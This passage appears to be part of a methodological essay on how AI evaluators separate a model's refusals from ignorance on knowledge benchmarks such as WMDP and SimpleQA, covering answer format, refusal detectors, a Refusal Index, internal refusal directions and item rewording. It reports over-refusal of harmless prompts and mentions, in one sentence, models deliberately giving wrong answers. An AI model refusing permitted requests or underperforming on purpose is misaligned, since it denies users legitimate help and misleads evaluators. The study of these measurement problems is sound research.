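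Disabling the ten attention heads that contributed most to the letters' probabilities lowered the average probability of the correct letter from 77% to about 65% on items that Llama usually refused in open form but answered correctly in multiple-choice form. It also raised the probability of the refusal word from less than 1% to about 5%. Disabling ten randomly chosen heads in the same layers changed very little, so the effect was specific to the heads that promote a letter.

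The effect was also small, with only about a third of the probability that the correct letter lost going to the refusal word. The ten heads are mostly in layers 24 to 31, well after the letter's probability jumps, so the experiment tests only the last stage of the choice. Refusal did not return at all in Qwen. It also did not return when the system prompt told the model to reply with a letter, which is a serious gap because the main multiple-choice runs used a similar system prompt. The experiment shows that choosing a letter can compete with refusal in one model, but it does not show that this competition explains why refusals almost disappear.

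### The effect of asking for a letter

Multiple-choice prompts usually combine a question, a set of options and an instruction about the reply format. Epifantsev and colleagues separated these parts, using 154 items that Llama usually refused in open form but got right in multiple-choice form. Every prompt included the options, but the researchers varied whether it also introduced the item as a multiple-choice question and whether it asked for only a letter.

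| What the prompt contained besides the question | Probability of the refusal word |
|---|---|
| Options | About 50% |
| Options and an introduction | 34% to 52% |
| Options, an introduction and the letter instruction | About 5% |

With the letter instruction, the probability of the correct letter rose to about 75%. Three wordings of the instruction had similar effects, and putting it in the system prompt rather than the user's message made no detectable difference.

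The options may still account for some of the drop. Llama refused each of these items in at least 6 of its 10 open runs, so its average refusal rate was at least 60%, compared with about 50% once the options were present. Some of that difference could be chance, because the researchers picked these items for their high refusal counts. The fall from 50% to 5% with the instruction is much larger and comes from a direct comparison. The instruction also made Qwen commit to a letter, but that test had only 40 items.

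Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024. Five of the six models they tested refused survey questions most often when the instructions were least strict about answer format.

An evaluator can't assume that every multiple-choice test suppresses refusals. Many current tests ask a model to reason step by step before it gives its letter, as one of Vals AI's two GPQA prompts does, so the model could refuse before giving one. Epifantsev and colleagues tested only immediate answers, with Qwen's reasoning mode switched off, so their results may not apply to models that reason first. The two models they tested are also far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

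Some evidence suggests that the effect is more general. Epifantsev and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, who found that forced-choice questions reduced refusals across 14 models. But Chen and colleagues wrote their questions so that no option allowed a refusal, whereas WMDP is an ordinary exam with one correct answer per item.

### Score changes on other benchmarks

Question format can also change scores on tests where refusal is not the main concern. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave five models 220 items in multiple-choice and open form. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, were much more capable than the two in the WMDP experiment.

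| Test | Items | Multiple-choice | Open | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting pressure to agree with the user | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Avoiding social bias (BBQ) | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Scores on the three safety tests were about 5 to 20 points higher in open form than in multiple-choice form. The format also changed which model best resisted pressure to agree. GPT-5.2 led in multiple-choice form with 57.1%, and Opus led in open form with 75.0%. Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus and recommends that an independent team repeat the work with another model.

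The MMLU result is the most relevant to knowledge benchmarks. All five models scored 7 to 11 points lower in open form, but refusals may not be the reason. With four options, a model that knows 80.5% of the answers and guesses at random on the rest would score about 85.4%. Without options to guess from, it would score 80.5%, so losing the lucky guesses could account for about half of the drop. Faulty questions also account for some of it, because three of the 50 items still referred to options that had been removed. Excluding those items shrinks the gap in the direct runs from 8.8 points to 6.0.

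Gringras also used different graders for the two formats. A program extracted the letter from multiple-choice replies, while another language model judged the open ones, so the changes in score could come from the grading as well as the models' answers. The 10 questions about AI provide little evidence either way, because the 95% interval for their change in score runs from −16 to +15 points. None of the tests measured hazardous knowledge, so Gringras's results support the general claim that format matters but do not replicate the WMDP finding.

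Another of Gringras's results raises doubts about the phrase matching that the WMDP researchers used to detect refusals in open form. Gringras classified 11,622 replies to a different set of prompts with both a phrase-matching program and a language-model judge. The two agreed at only 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Phrase matching would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of the study's five exploratory findings. Many of those replies came from multi-step systems that produce long text, so phrase matching may work better on the shorter WMDP replies. Even so, some of Llama's 3,713 open refusals may be abstentions, such as complaints that a question makes no sense without its options.

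### Knowledge and willingness in the two formats

Models rarely refuse multiple-choice items that ask only for a letter, so a low score on them is better evidence of ignorance than a low score in open form would be. It still isn't proof, as Gemma-7b's 30.2% on MMLU shows. A high score shows that the model can recognise the right answer among four options, but not that it could produce the answer without them.

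Multiple-choice items are almost useless for measuring a model's willingness to answer. Llama's multiple-choice refusal rate is near zero both for items that it never refuses in open form and for items that it usually refuses, so an evaluator cannot use the rate to distinguish them. Epifantsev and colleagues recommend reporting open-form results alongside multiple-choice scores. An evaluator can then estimate knowledge from the multiple-choice scores and willingness from the open-form results.

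The multiple-choice format may also hide that a model does not know the answer, just as it may hide that the model would refuse the question in open form. Epifantsev and colleagues cite research by Góral and colleagues (2025), who gave models questions on which every option was wrong. Models with safety training tended to pick one of the wrong options instead of declining to answer.

Counting refusals as wrong would only modestly lower the open-form scores of the two models in the WMDP experiment. Llama refused 10.1% of the time, so its score could fall by at most 10.1 points. If it would have answered 60% of the refused questions correctly, the drop would be about 6 points. Qwen's score could fall by at most 1.3 points.

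The format is also no protection against provider filters, which blocked around 40% of GPQA Diamond's four-choice questions when Vals AI tested Fable 5.

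## How can an evaluator tell "will not say" from "does not know"?

When a model answers in its own words, the evaluator has to sort the replies before scoring them, and some are hard to classify. "I can't answer that" could be a refusal or an admission of ignorance. Reading the replies closely settles most cases. For the rest, an evaluator can ask again and require an answer, or study the internal state of an open model, but neither method works well yet on dangerous subjects.

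### Sorting the replies

Suppose an evaluator asks the earlier question about the Gram stain in open form. The evaluator first checks the provider's record of the call, because a filter may have stopped the question before it reached the model. If the model did reply, the evaluator looks for an answer in the text. The evaluator marks a complete answer right or wrong, even if the sentences around it sound reluctant, and puts a partial answer in a separate category. The reason for declining matters only when the reply contains no answer.

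| What the evaluator finds | Class |
|---|---|
| No text, and a status field that reports a content filter | Provider block |
| "I can't discuss bacteria, for safety reasons." | Explicit refusal |
| "I don't know which stain that is." | Abstention |
| "I'd rather not go into laboratory methods, but it starts with a violet dye." | Hedged partial answer |
| "The Giemsa stain." | Wrong answer |
| "I'd be careful with this subject, but it's the Gram stain." | Correct answer |

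In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) also classify a reply by what it delivers, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then comply, or the reverse. They sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models. The models complied fully with 17% of requests and partly with 4%, a provider filter blocked 2%, and the other 77% got replies that did not do what the user asked. Of that 77%, 70% gave an ethical reason, 6% cited the model's rules, 1% claimed a lack of ability, and 23% gave no reason.

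On a knowledge benchmark, a bare "I can't help with that" could mean that the model won't answer or that it doesn't know the answer. This causes little trouble on openly harmful prompts, where the reason for refusing is obvious. Some models rarely give a reason; GPT-4o gave none in 92% of its refusals. Assigning all unexplained replies to one class is guesswork, so it is safer to count them separately. A stated reason is better evidence but isn't conclusive, since a model may claim to be unable to do something it was trained to decline.

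### Four detectors and their errors

A provider's status code is the most reliable sign of a block, if the evaluator knows where to look. But it doesn't flag refusals that the model writes itself, which far outnumbered blocks in Li, Wang and colleagues' experiment.

Phrase matching is cheap and finds many of those refusals, but it misses the indirect ones. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, checked a phrase list against human labels on 200 replies to biology prompts. It missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly indirect ones, though 93% of the replies it flagged were real refusals. Those rates imply the following counts:

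| | List flags a refusal | List flags nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Humans see a refusal | 53 | 41 |
| Humans see no refusal | 4 | 102 |

The list and the humans agree on 155 replies, or 77.5%. That sounds respectable, but two labellers who ignored the text would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

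The human annotators labelled 47% of the replies as refusals, and the list labelled 28.5%. They agreed on 77.5% of the replies, but would agree on 51.3% by chance (0.47 × 0.285 + 0.53 × 0.715), so kappa is (0.775 − 0.513)/(1 − 0.513), or about 0.54. A small language model that other researchers had trained on human-labelled refusals reached a kappa of 0.80 in the same test, close to the 0.81 between the human annotators.

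Phrase matching did much better when Joad and colleagues tested it on replies to XSTest. It agreed with human labels 90.0% of the time, for a kappa of 0.80, while a trained classifier called WildGuard reached 96.3% and 0.93. But they scored the detectors only on replies that all their annotators had labelled the same way, which removes the hardest cases. Gringras's comparison suggested that longer replies may also be harder to classify.

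Phrase lists also go out of date. Li, Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0% and 4%. A list built around "sorry" could make the newer models look as if they had stopped refusing. Trained classifiers have a similar weakness. *A Framework for Evaluating Safety Risks in Real-World LLM Applications* (2025) points out that their developers often use generic data, which may not include the way a particular application declines requests.

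A general-purpose judge model handles new wording better. Li, Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as their judge. It matched the human labels for full, partial or no compliance on 95 of 100 replies (kappa 0.86), and for the reason on 72 of the 77 non-compliant ones. Claude Opus 4.8, given the same instructions, agreed with GPT-5.5 at 0.87 on compliance. This agreement is reassuring, but the two judges could share a mistake, so it doesn't replace the comparison with humans. GPT-5.5 also declined to classify about 0.5% of the replies because of their content.

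Some judges make the opposite error and label answers as refusals. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of cultural knowledge in language models, identified refusals with a phrase list followed by a small judge, Gemma-3-4B. Three people reviewed 500 replies that the judge had labelled as refusals and found that 27.2% contained a substantive answer. The reviewers agreed almost perfectly (0.976 on Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters), so most of these were errors rather than borderline cases. A rule-based screen flagged 27.6% of the sample but 36.5% of all 218,901 judge-labelled refusals. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap, so the sample may not represent the full set. The reviewers also saw only replies labelled as refusals, so their check cannot show how many refusals the judge missed.

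Evaluators check the other detectors against human review, but people struggle with partial answers too. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two annotators sorted 500 samples into compliance, partial refusal and refusal. They agreed on 95.8% overall, with a kappa of 0.84, but agreement was 97% for refusals, 79% for compliance and only 49% for partial refusals. Overall agreement was still high because most of the replies were refusals, and the published numbers imply that chance alone would have produced about 73% agreement. An evaluator who expects many hedged answers should therefore report agreement for each class.

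A model may also give a wrong answer on purpose, and no refusal detector catches that, because the reply looks like an ordinary mistake.

### How detector errors change a score

Model A from the earlier example gave 54 right answers, 6 wrong ones and 40 refusals. Suppose a phrase list misses 17 of the 40 refusals because the model hedged them, about the same share that Quan and colleagues' list missed. The grader finds no correct answer in those 17 replies and marks them wrong. Suppose instead that a judge finds all 40 refusals but also labels 15 answers, 14 of them correct, as refusals. Then 27% of its refusal labels are wrong, as in *The Alignment Veto*.

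| | Correct labels | List misses 17 refusals | Judge discards 15 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 54 | 54 | 40 |
| Wrong | 6 | 23 | 5 |
| Refused | 40 | 23 | 55 |
| Refusals count as wrong | 54% | 54% | 40% |
| Accuracy among answered items | 90% | 70% | 89% |
| Worst-case bounds on the whole test | 54% to 94% | 54% to 77% | 40% to 95% |

The missed refusals lower accuracy among answered items by 20 points but don't change the raw score. The discarded answers lower the raw score but barely change accuracy among answered items. Missed refusals also make the worst-case bounds invalid. Model A would have scored 90% if it had answered everything, but the new upper bound is 77%.

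An evaluator can guard against both errors by having people check a random sample of the replies under each label. The evaluator can also estimate how much the remaining errors could change the result. Quan and colleagues simulated their judge's mistakes and found that the simulated mistakes shifted their final measure by at most 1.5 points.

### Asking twice

Correctly labeling a response as a refusal does not show whether the model could have answered. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* tests this by asking declined questions a second time. The first prompt lets the model return "unanswered" when it is unsure. The second prompt, used only for the questions it declined, tells the model to always answer and includes ten worked examples that all give answers.

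Suppose a model declines 40 of 100 questions in the first pass and gets 15 of those right in the second:

| | Right when it answers | Wrong when it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Declined in the first pass | 15 | 25 |
| Answered in the first pass | 40 | 20 |

The model's accuracy is 67% on the items it answered in the first pass and 55% on the whole test. The evaluator no longer has to assume anything about the declined items, because the second pass measured the model's accuracy on them (37.5%).

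The study summarises such a table in a Refusal Index, which is the rank correlation between the probability that a model declines a question and the probability that it gets the question wrong. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to decline a harder question, and 0 if its abstentions are unrelated to difficulty. Dropping the declined questions would be harmless only for a model that scores 0.

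Two passes don't reveal these probabilities, only whether the model declined and whether it was right. The researchers therefore assume that every question has two hidden scores, one for the tendency to decline and one for difficulty, which follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The model declines when the first score passes a threshold, and gets the question wrong when the second passes another. The overall rates fix the thresholds (40% declined and 45% wrong in the example), and the researchers choose the ρ that best fits the four counts. A standard formula converts it to a rank correlation:

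Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2)

In the example, ρ is about 0.44 and the index is about 0.42. If the model had been wrong equally often on the questions it declined and the questions it answered (a third of the time in each group), the index would be 0.

The study tested 16 models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. These five show the range:

| Model | Declined | Right, out of all questions | Accuracy among answered items | Refusal Index |
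|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 9% | 58% | 0.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 93% | 2% | 37% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 50% | 16% | 32% | 0.42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6% | 34% | 36% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 41% | 8% | 14% | 0.12 |

All 16 models scored above zero on the index, so accuracy on the questions a model answers generally overstates what it knows on this kind of test. But none came close to 1. A model's family predicted its score better than its size or accuracy did, and accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation in scores. On tests that supplied a text with each question, the index for five models averaged 0.24 when the text contradicted itself and 0.32 when it lacked the answer, compared with 0.48 on questions drawn from Wikipedia.

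The index also changed little when the researchers made five of the models more or less cautious. Across four first-pass prompts, its standard deviation averaged 9% of its mean, compared with 19% for accuracy among answered items and 39% for the refusal rate. Gemma-3-12B was an exception at 23%, and the model's published interval on SimpleQA (−0.07 to 0.19) does not contain its published index of 0.25. The index also needs a fairly large test, with about 25% more questions than accuracy among answered items needs for the same precision.

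The study warns, with good reason, that its method may not carry over to safety refusals. It is fair to instruct a model to always answer when the question is who was mayor of a city in 1971. On a dangerous subject, following the same instruction would mean setting aside its safety training, and a well-trained model will keep refusing. A provider filter may also block the question with or without the instruction.

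The study counts any non-answer in the second pass as wrong, so those repeated refusals look like ignorance. That is reasonable for SimpleQA, where models rarely decline twice. But if a model refuses 40 hazardous items on safety grounds in both passes, all 40 count as wrong and the index rises to 1. The model then seems to recognise perfectly what it does not know, even though the evaluator has learned nothing about its knowledge of those items.

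Multiple-choice questions can serve as a rough second pass for models that refuse only the open form. Measured this way, Llama-3.1-8B's Refusal Index on WMDP would be near zero, because the model did about as well on the items it refused in open form as on the others.

### Two kinds of refusal inside the model

If abstentions and safety refusals come from different processes, a researcher with access to a model's internal state might be able to tell them apart without a second pass. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* looked for such a difference in 213 sets of four matched prompts. A set modeled on the paper's templates might contain questions about how to find the phone number of an invented museum (which the model can't know), a private individual (which it shouldn't give out), a real museum and a public library. The last two are controls that the model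 should answer.

The researchers used Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each in its original form and in a version with extra training in both kinds of refusal. They kept a set of four prompts only if all six models declined the two they were meant to decline and answered the two controls. They then calculated a separate refusal direction for each kind by comparing the declined prompts with their matching controls.

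The two directions were similar. In the layer where they agreed most, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79, depending on the model. That is higher than Joad and colleagues typically found between categories of refusal, perhaps partly because these figures come from the layer with the closest match.

A classifier trained to separate safety refusals from their controls was also 80% to 86% accurate on abstentions, where guessing would give 50%. A detector trained on safety refusals would therefore flag many abstentions too, so it would be poor at telling the two apart. A classifier trained on abstentions was less accurate on safety refusals, at 58% to 63%.

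The difference between abstentions and safety refusals appeared late in the model. The researchers took the part of the final layer's abstention direction that safety refusals did not share, and measured how strongly each kind of refusal pointed along it in earlier layers. Both stayed near zero until the last few layers, where they split sharply. Choosing the final layer as the reference could have produced this pattern by itself, but the split remained late with many other reference layers. When the researchers translated the directions into words, the shared part favoured "sorry" and "regret", while the part that differed favoured words such as "presently" for abstentions and "legal" and "privacy" for safety refusals. They conclude that a model first commits to declining and then specifies the reason.

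In a side test, a classifier that separated declined prompts from answered ones beat a control trained on shuffled labels by about 0.45, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier that separated the two kinds of refusal beat its control by only about 0.11. This is the most worrying result for evaluators, because they have to classify individual prompts, which can overlap even when the averages differ clearly. The test also used unusually clear cases, since the selection removed any set that even one of the six models handled unexpectedly.

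A safety refusal also does not prove that the model represented the question as harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* compared the internal states of three small open models at the end of the user's request and at the end of the formatting that follows it. When the models refused a harmless request, their state at the first point mostly resembled their state for other harmless requests, but by the second point it resembled their state for refused requests.

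To test whether the two signals are different, the researchers added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. The models normally answered "No". Pushing a model's state in the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while pushing it in the refusal direction generally left the answer as "No". If larger models work the same way, they may sometimes refuse a harmless benchmark item because of surface features of its wording, even though their internal state marks the item as safe. This remains uncertain for current commercial models, because outside researchers cannot inspect their internal states.

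## Is a reworded question still the same test item?

A rewording experiment is evidence about a model's willingness to answer only if both versions of an item require the same knowledge. If the misuse version is also harder, the model may get it wrong or abstain because it is unsure, and the evaluator could mistake that for an effect of the framing. Human testing has the same problem with parallel forms, which are versions of a test meant to give consistent results. *From Prompts to Constructs* calls parallel-forms reliability critical for language models because they are so sensitive to prompts.

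### A good rewrite and a bad one

Suppose an evaluator wants to add misuse framing to the item "Which gas does yeast release as dough rises?" The options are (A) oxygen, (B) carbon dioxide, (C) nitrogen, and (D) hydrogen.

A good rewrite adds "I want to wreck a baking contest" before the question and changes nothing else. A bad rewrite also changes the question and its options. It might read, "I want to wreck a baking contest, and my rival's dough has been rising since last night. Which product of fermentation should I let out of it, and when?", with the options (A) alcohol, at once; (B) carbon dioxide, after the final rise and just before baking; (C) lactic acid, at once; and (D) water, at once.

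The answer is still B, but six things have changed besides the framing:

| Feature | Original item | Bad rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Fact requested | The gas that yeast releases | The gas and the best time to let it out |
| Detail required | A name | A name and a time |
| Difficulty | Yeast makes none of the wrong options in dough | Two wrong options are also products of fermentation |
| Clues in the options | All four look alike | The right option is the longest and has its own time |
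| Length of the question | 8 words | 29 words |
| Task | Recall a fact | Advise a saboteur |

Some of these changes make the item harder, and others make it easier. They could cancel out, so an unchanged score would not prove that the two versions are equivalent. If models refuse the bad rewrite more often, the evaluator cannot tell whether the stated purpose or the request for a plan caused the extra refusals. The misconduct rewrites that asked for a judgement instead of help had the same problem.

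Replacing a wrong option can change an item even if the question stays the same. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 189 models on 31,554 multiple-choice items. Its ranking of the models based only on their wrong answers nearly matched the ranking based on all their answers (a correlation of 0.943). A tempting wrong option therefore provides information about ability that a silly one would not.

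The order of the options matters too. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, compared two versions of a small Mistral model on 250 questions about humorous names. The two versions got 109 and 113 right, but one was about 30 points better on questions where the answer was A, and the other was about 35 points better where it was C. A rewrite could therefore change a model's score just by moving the right answer from A to C.

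### Harder questions with nothing new to refuse

In *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding*, Ivanov and Volkov (2025) made old benchmarks harder without writing new questions. In one experiment, they added city names as extra wrong options to WMDP's biology items. One item asks which body cavity contains the pituitary gland. The answer is the cranial cavity, and the new options included Delhi, Kyoto and Lagos.

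Scores fell by 9% to 13% of their original value when the number of options rose from 4 to 10, and by 11% to 17% when it rose to 26, even though nobody who knows biology would choose a city as the answer. Having fewer lucky guesses explains only part of this drop. A model that knows 80% of the answers and guesses at random on the rest would score 85% with four options and 82% with ten, a relative drop of 3.5%.

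Ivanov and Volkov also asked models two questions at a time. The effect on accuracy varied widely between models. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, GPT-4o mini solved only a third of the questions it had solved when asked one at a time. Training GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on paired questions reduced the drop but did not remove it, so unfamiliarity with the format was probably only part of the cause.

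Ivanov and Volkov did not count refusals, but a list of cities gives a model no new reason to refuse, so the lower scores probably mean the items became harder. They tested models from 2024 and expected reasoning models to do better.

### Expert review and the answer key

Experts should compare the original and reworded questions before any model answers them, without knowing which is the original. An added sentence that suggests misuse reveals the purpose of the experiment, so the experts can first compare the questions without it, then judge whether it changes what counts as a correct answer.

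In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used both models and human annotators to check neutral paraphrases. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases and then judged whether each one asked for exactly the same information as the original. Another model tested whether each version implied the other. Human annotators judged about 1,250 pairs, with 92% to 98% agreement depending on the benchmark. If the disagreements reflect real faults, a set of 200 pairs would contain between 4 and 16 bad ones, enough to produce a small framing effect by themselves.

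When a question has misuse framing, the test of mutual implication should compare only the questions and leave out the framing. "I want to wreck a baking contest" adds information that the neutral version lacks, so even the good rewrite would fail the test if the framing were included.

Reviewers should also answer both versions without seeing the key. If their answers differ, the evaluator should drop or repair the pair. A program can catch some mistakes earlier. For mathematics problems, *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) requires a paraphrase to ask for the same final quantity without adding or removing constraints. It automatically rejects any paraphrase whose numbers differ from the original's. A program could check the names of organisms and substances in biology items the same way.

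### Errors in the original benchmark

A question and its reworded version can share a wrong answer key. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used the answers of 114 models to look for such errors in 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. On a sound item, stronger models choose the keyed answer more often than weaker models do. If they choose it less often, the key may be wrong. Land and Bikel fitted both patterns to each item and ranked the items by how much better the second pattern fitted.

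The second pattern fitted better on 874 items. Of these, 81% had a wrong key or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding those with no clear best answer, 95% had a wrong key. However, GPT-5.4 decided which keys were wrong after considering several other models' judgements, so these figures measure agreement with language models rather than with experts. The audit also treated GPQA Diamond's keys as correct because checking them takes specialist knowledge.

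Some of the errors came from mechanical labelling rules, and others were carried over from older benchmarks. A reworded benchmark likewise keeps the errors of the original. If the answer key is wrong, a model that knows the true answer loses the point on the neutral version. When it then refuses the misuse version, the evaluator wrongly concludes that the model didn't know the answer.

Refusals could also distort the audit. If the strongest models refuse an item and the evaluator counts those refusals as wrong answers, a correct answer key will look faulty. The evaluator should therefore set refusals aside before looking for faulty keys.

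### Trials on models that rarely refuse

A model that almost never refuses can show whether a rewrite has made an item harder, because refusals would not explain a drop in its accuracy. Qwen3-8B is one candidate. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* that it refused only 21 of 1,000 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, and refused 1.3% of the time on open WMDP questions.

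The model also has to answer enough questions correctly at first for a drop in its score to be visible. In Faghih and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B answered only 3.0% of SimpleQA's questions correctly in their original wording, so even a very bad rewrite could hardly lower its score. Llama 3.3 70B, which refused 0.1% of RefusalBench's protein-design prompts, may be a better choice for difficult items.

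### Neutral paraphrases as a control

Any rewording might change how often a model refuses, so the evaluator needs a third version of each item that changes the wording as much as the misuse version does but suggests nothing harmful. Suppose a model refuses 8% of the original items, 14% of the neutral paraphrases and 30% of the misuse versions. Rewording alone accounts for 6 points of the 22-point increase, so the best estimate of the framing effect is 16 points.

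Wording can greatly change how often models refuse harmless questions. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) compared several phrasings of requests for local doctors, restaurants and other services. Models never refused requests for a list, but when requests for doctors and nursing homes were phrased in terms of advice or trust, they refused 64% to 84% of the time. Giving advice is arguably a different task from listing names, so not all of that difference comes from wording.

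The effect of rewording on refusals varies by task. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that changing the prompt greatly affected refusals when models judged whether text was offensive, but had almost no effect when they judged whether one sentence followed from another. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the effect of neutral rewording measured on one benchmark will hold on another.

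An innocent sentence can also change how often a model refuses. Three of the four small models that Kucherenko and colleagues tested refused harmless prompts significantly more often when the user claimed to be a defence lawyer or to work for a supreme court. With paragraphs from Swiss court judgments in English, the supreme-court claim raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusals from 18.8% to 69.0%. The exact phrasing of the claim made no significant difference, which suggests that the models reacted to its content. A claim like this in the control version could hide the effect of a misuse framing or even make the framing seem to reduce refusals.

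The control should also use the same kind of edit as the misuse version. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reworded a prompt that asked a model to label text. Restructuring the clauses shifted the results by 8 to 28 points compared with other phrasings, while swapping synonyms shifted them by only 3 points, which could be chance. If the misuse version has a new sentence structure, a control that only swaps synonyms changes too little. Using several paraphrases of each item also reduces the influence of any one odd phrasing.

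Another disadvantage of published wording is that models may have memorised it. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, found that two 7-billion-parameter models were less accurate on paraphrased school science questions, as they would be if they had partly memorised the originals. Comparing a new misuse version with a new neutral paraphrase is fairer, since the model is unlikely to have seen either.

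Neutral paraphrasing usually has a fairly small effect on average accuracy. When Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on four benchmarks of factual questions and mathematics, the change was typically no more than 5 points, and the largest was 7.3 points.

Results on individual questions were much less stable. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3-1.7B scored 16.9% both with the original wording and when the researchers took its most common result across each question's different wordings, but its result changed on 23% of the questions. The models always gave their most likely response, so random sampling does not explain these changes.

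Some of that instability is in whether the model attempts an answer. On SimpleQA, the same model's result changed on 21.8% of questions, but it got only 1.1% right in the original wording and 0.6% when scored by its most common result. At most 1.7% of the questions could therefore have switched to or from a right answer, so about 20% must have switched between a wrong answer and no attempt. SimpleQA's questions are harmless, so these non-answers are probably abstentions. Without a neutral control, an evaluator could mistake a change like this for an effect of misuse framing.

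### Accuracy on items answered in both versions

After the main experiment, the evaluator can compare accuracy on the items that a model answered in both versions. In the earlier example of 200 pairs, McNemar's test showed no significant change in accuracy on the 135 items that the model answered both times.

That result does not prove that the versions are equally difficult. Accuracy on those questions fell by 1.5 points, with a 95% interval from a 3.1-point gain to a 6.1-point loss. An evaluator who had decided beforehand to accept a difference of at most 5 points could not yet rule out a larger one.

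The comparison also leaves out the 50 questions that the model refused only in misuse wording. Those might be the ones the rewrite made harder, and the evaluator would have to check them with another model that answers them.

### Differential item functioning

Average accuracy can stay the same even if some items become harder and others easier. To find such items, test developers check for differential item functioning (DIF). An item shows DIF when two groups of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly, as *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (2026) explains. For example, *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) examines two mathematics questions that favour people with a stronger background in English over others with the same mathematical ability.

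To apply this to rewording, the evaluator compares models that saw the neutral version with models that saw the misuse version. Suppose 60 models answered one item in neutral wording, and 60 others, mostly stronger, answered it in misuse wording. All 120 also answered a set of anchor items in the same neutral wording. The evaluator uses their anchor scores to sort them into three ability bands:

| Ability band | Neutral, right | Neutral, wrong | Misuse, right | Misuse, wrong |
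|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 | 18 | 2 | 8 |
| Middle | 12 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| High | 9 | 1 | 23 | 7 |
| All | 33 | 27 | 33 | 27 |

Within every band, models did worse on the misuse version of the item. Accuracy was 20% on that version against 40% on the other in the low band, 40% against 60% in the middle, and 77% against 90% in the high band. The versions look equally difficult overall, with 55% of models correct on each, because more of the strong models saw the misuse version.

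The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio combines the comparisons within the bands:

α = Σ(a × d / n) / Σ(b × c / n)

In each band, a and b are the numbers right and wrong in neutral wording, c and d are the numbers right and wrong in misuse wording, and n is the total number of models (40 here). For this item:

α = (2.4 + 3.6 + 1.575) / (0.9 + 1.6 + 0.575) ≈ 2.5

Among models of similar ability, the odds of a right answer are about 2.5 times as high with the neutral wording. But the Mantel–Haenszel statistic is about 2.9, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. With only 120 models, a difference this large could still be due to chance, and an evaluator who tests hundreds of items also has to allow for some false alarms.

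The table includes only models that answered. If refusals counted as wrong, a perfect rewrite could show DIF just because more models refused it.

When the same models answer both versions, the evaluator can use McNemar's test on each item instead. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) uses tests of this type to compare how often models give a usable answer to the Chinese and English versions of the same items. The paper does not call the differences differential item functioning (DIF) in the usual sense, because the analysis does not adjust for an underlying trait.

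DIF results depend on how the evaluator measures ability. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests on which "ability" means the tendency to refuse. When they matched models on their overall scores, 13 of the 398 items showed DIF. When they scored direct requests, requests within longer scenarios and copyright requests separately, only one item did.

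Matching on narrower scores seems better, but it can also hide real differences, because those scores come from the same items the evaluator is testing. For a virology item, the anchors should be other virology questions that nobody has reworded. Stewart and colleagues also point out that models from one developer share training methods and are not independent test-takers, so the 120 models in the example might provide much less evidence than 120 people would.

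Translation is the closest large-scale comparison to rewording. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave about 100 models translated versions of two benchmarks. On average, 48.3% of the tested items in a mathematics benchmark and 31.8% in a multilingual version of MMLU showed differential item functioning (DIF) relative to English. Adding one sentence to an English question is a much smaller change, so the share of items with DIF would probably be lower.

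Dhar and colleagues used the items whose difficulty ranking changed least across languages as anchors, but those items were translated too. Their method therefore removes any change in difficulty that the anchors share with the other items. If the anchors also had the misuse framing, and it made every item harder by the same amount, the method would find no DIF. For this reason, every model in the worked example answered the anchors in neutral wording.

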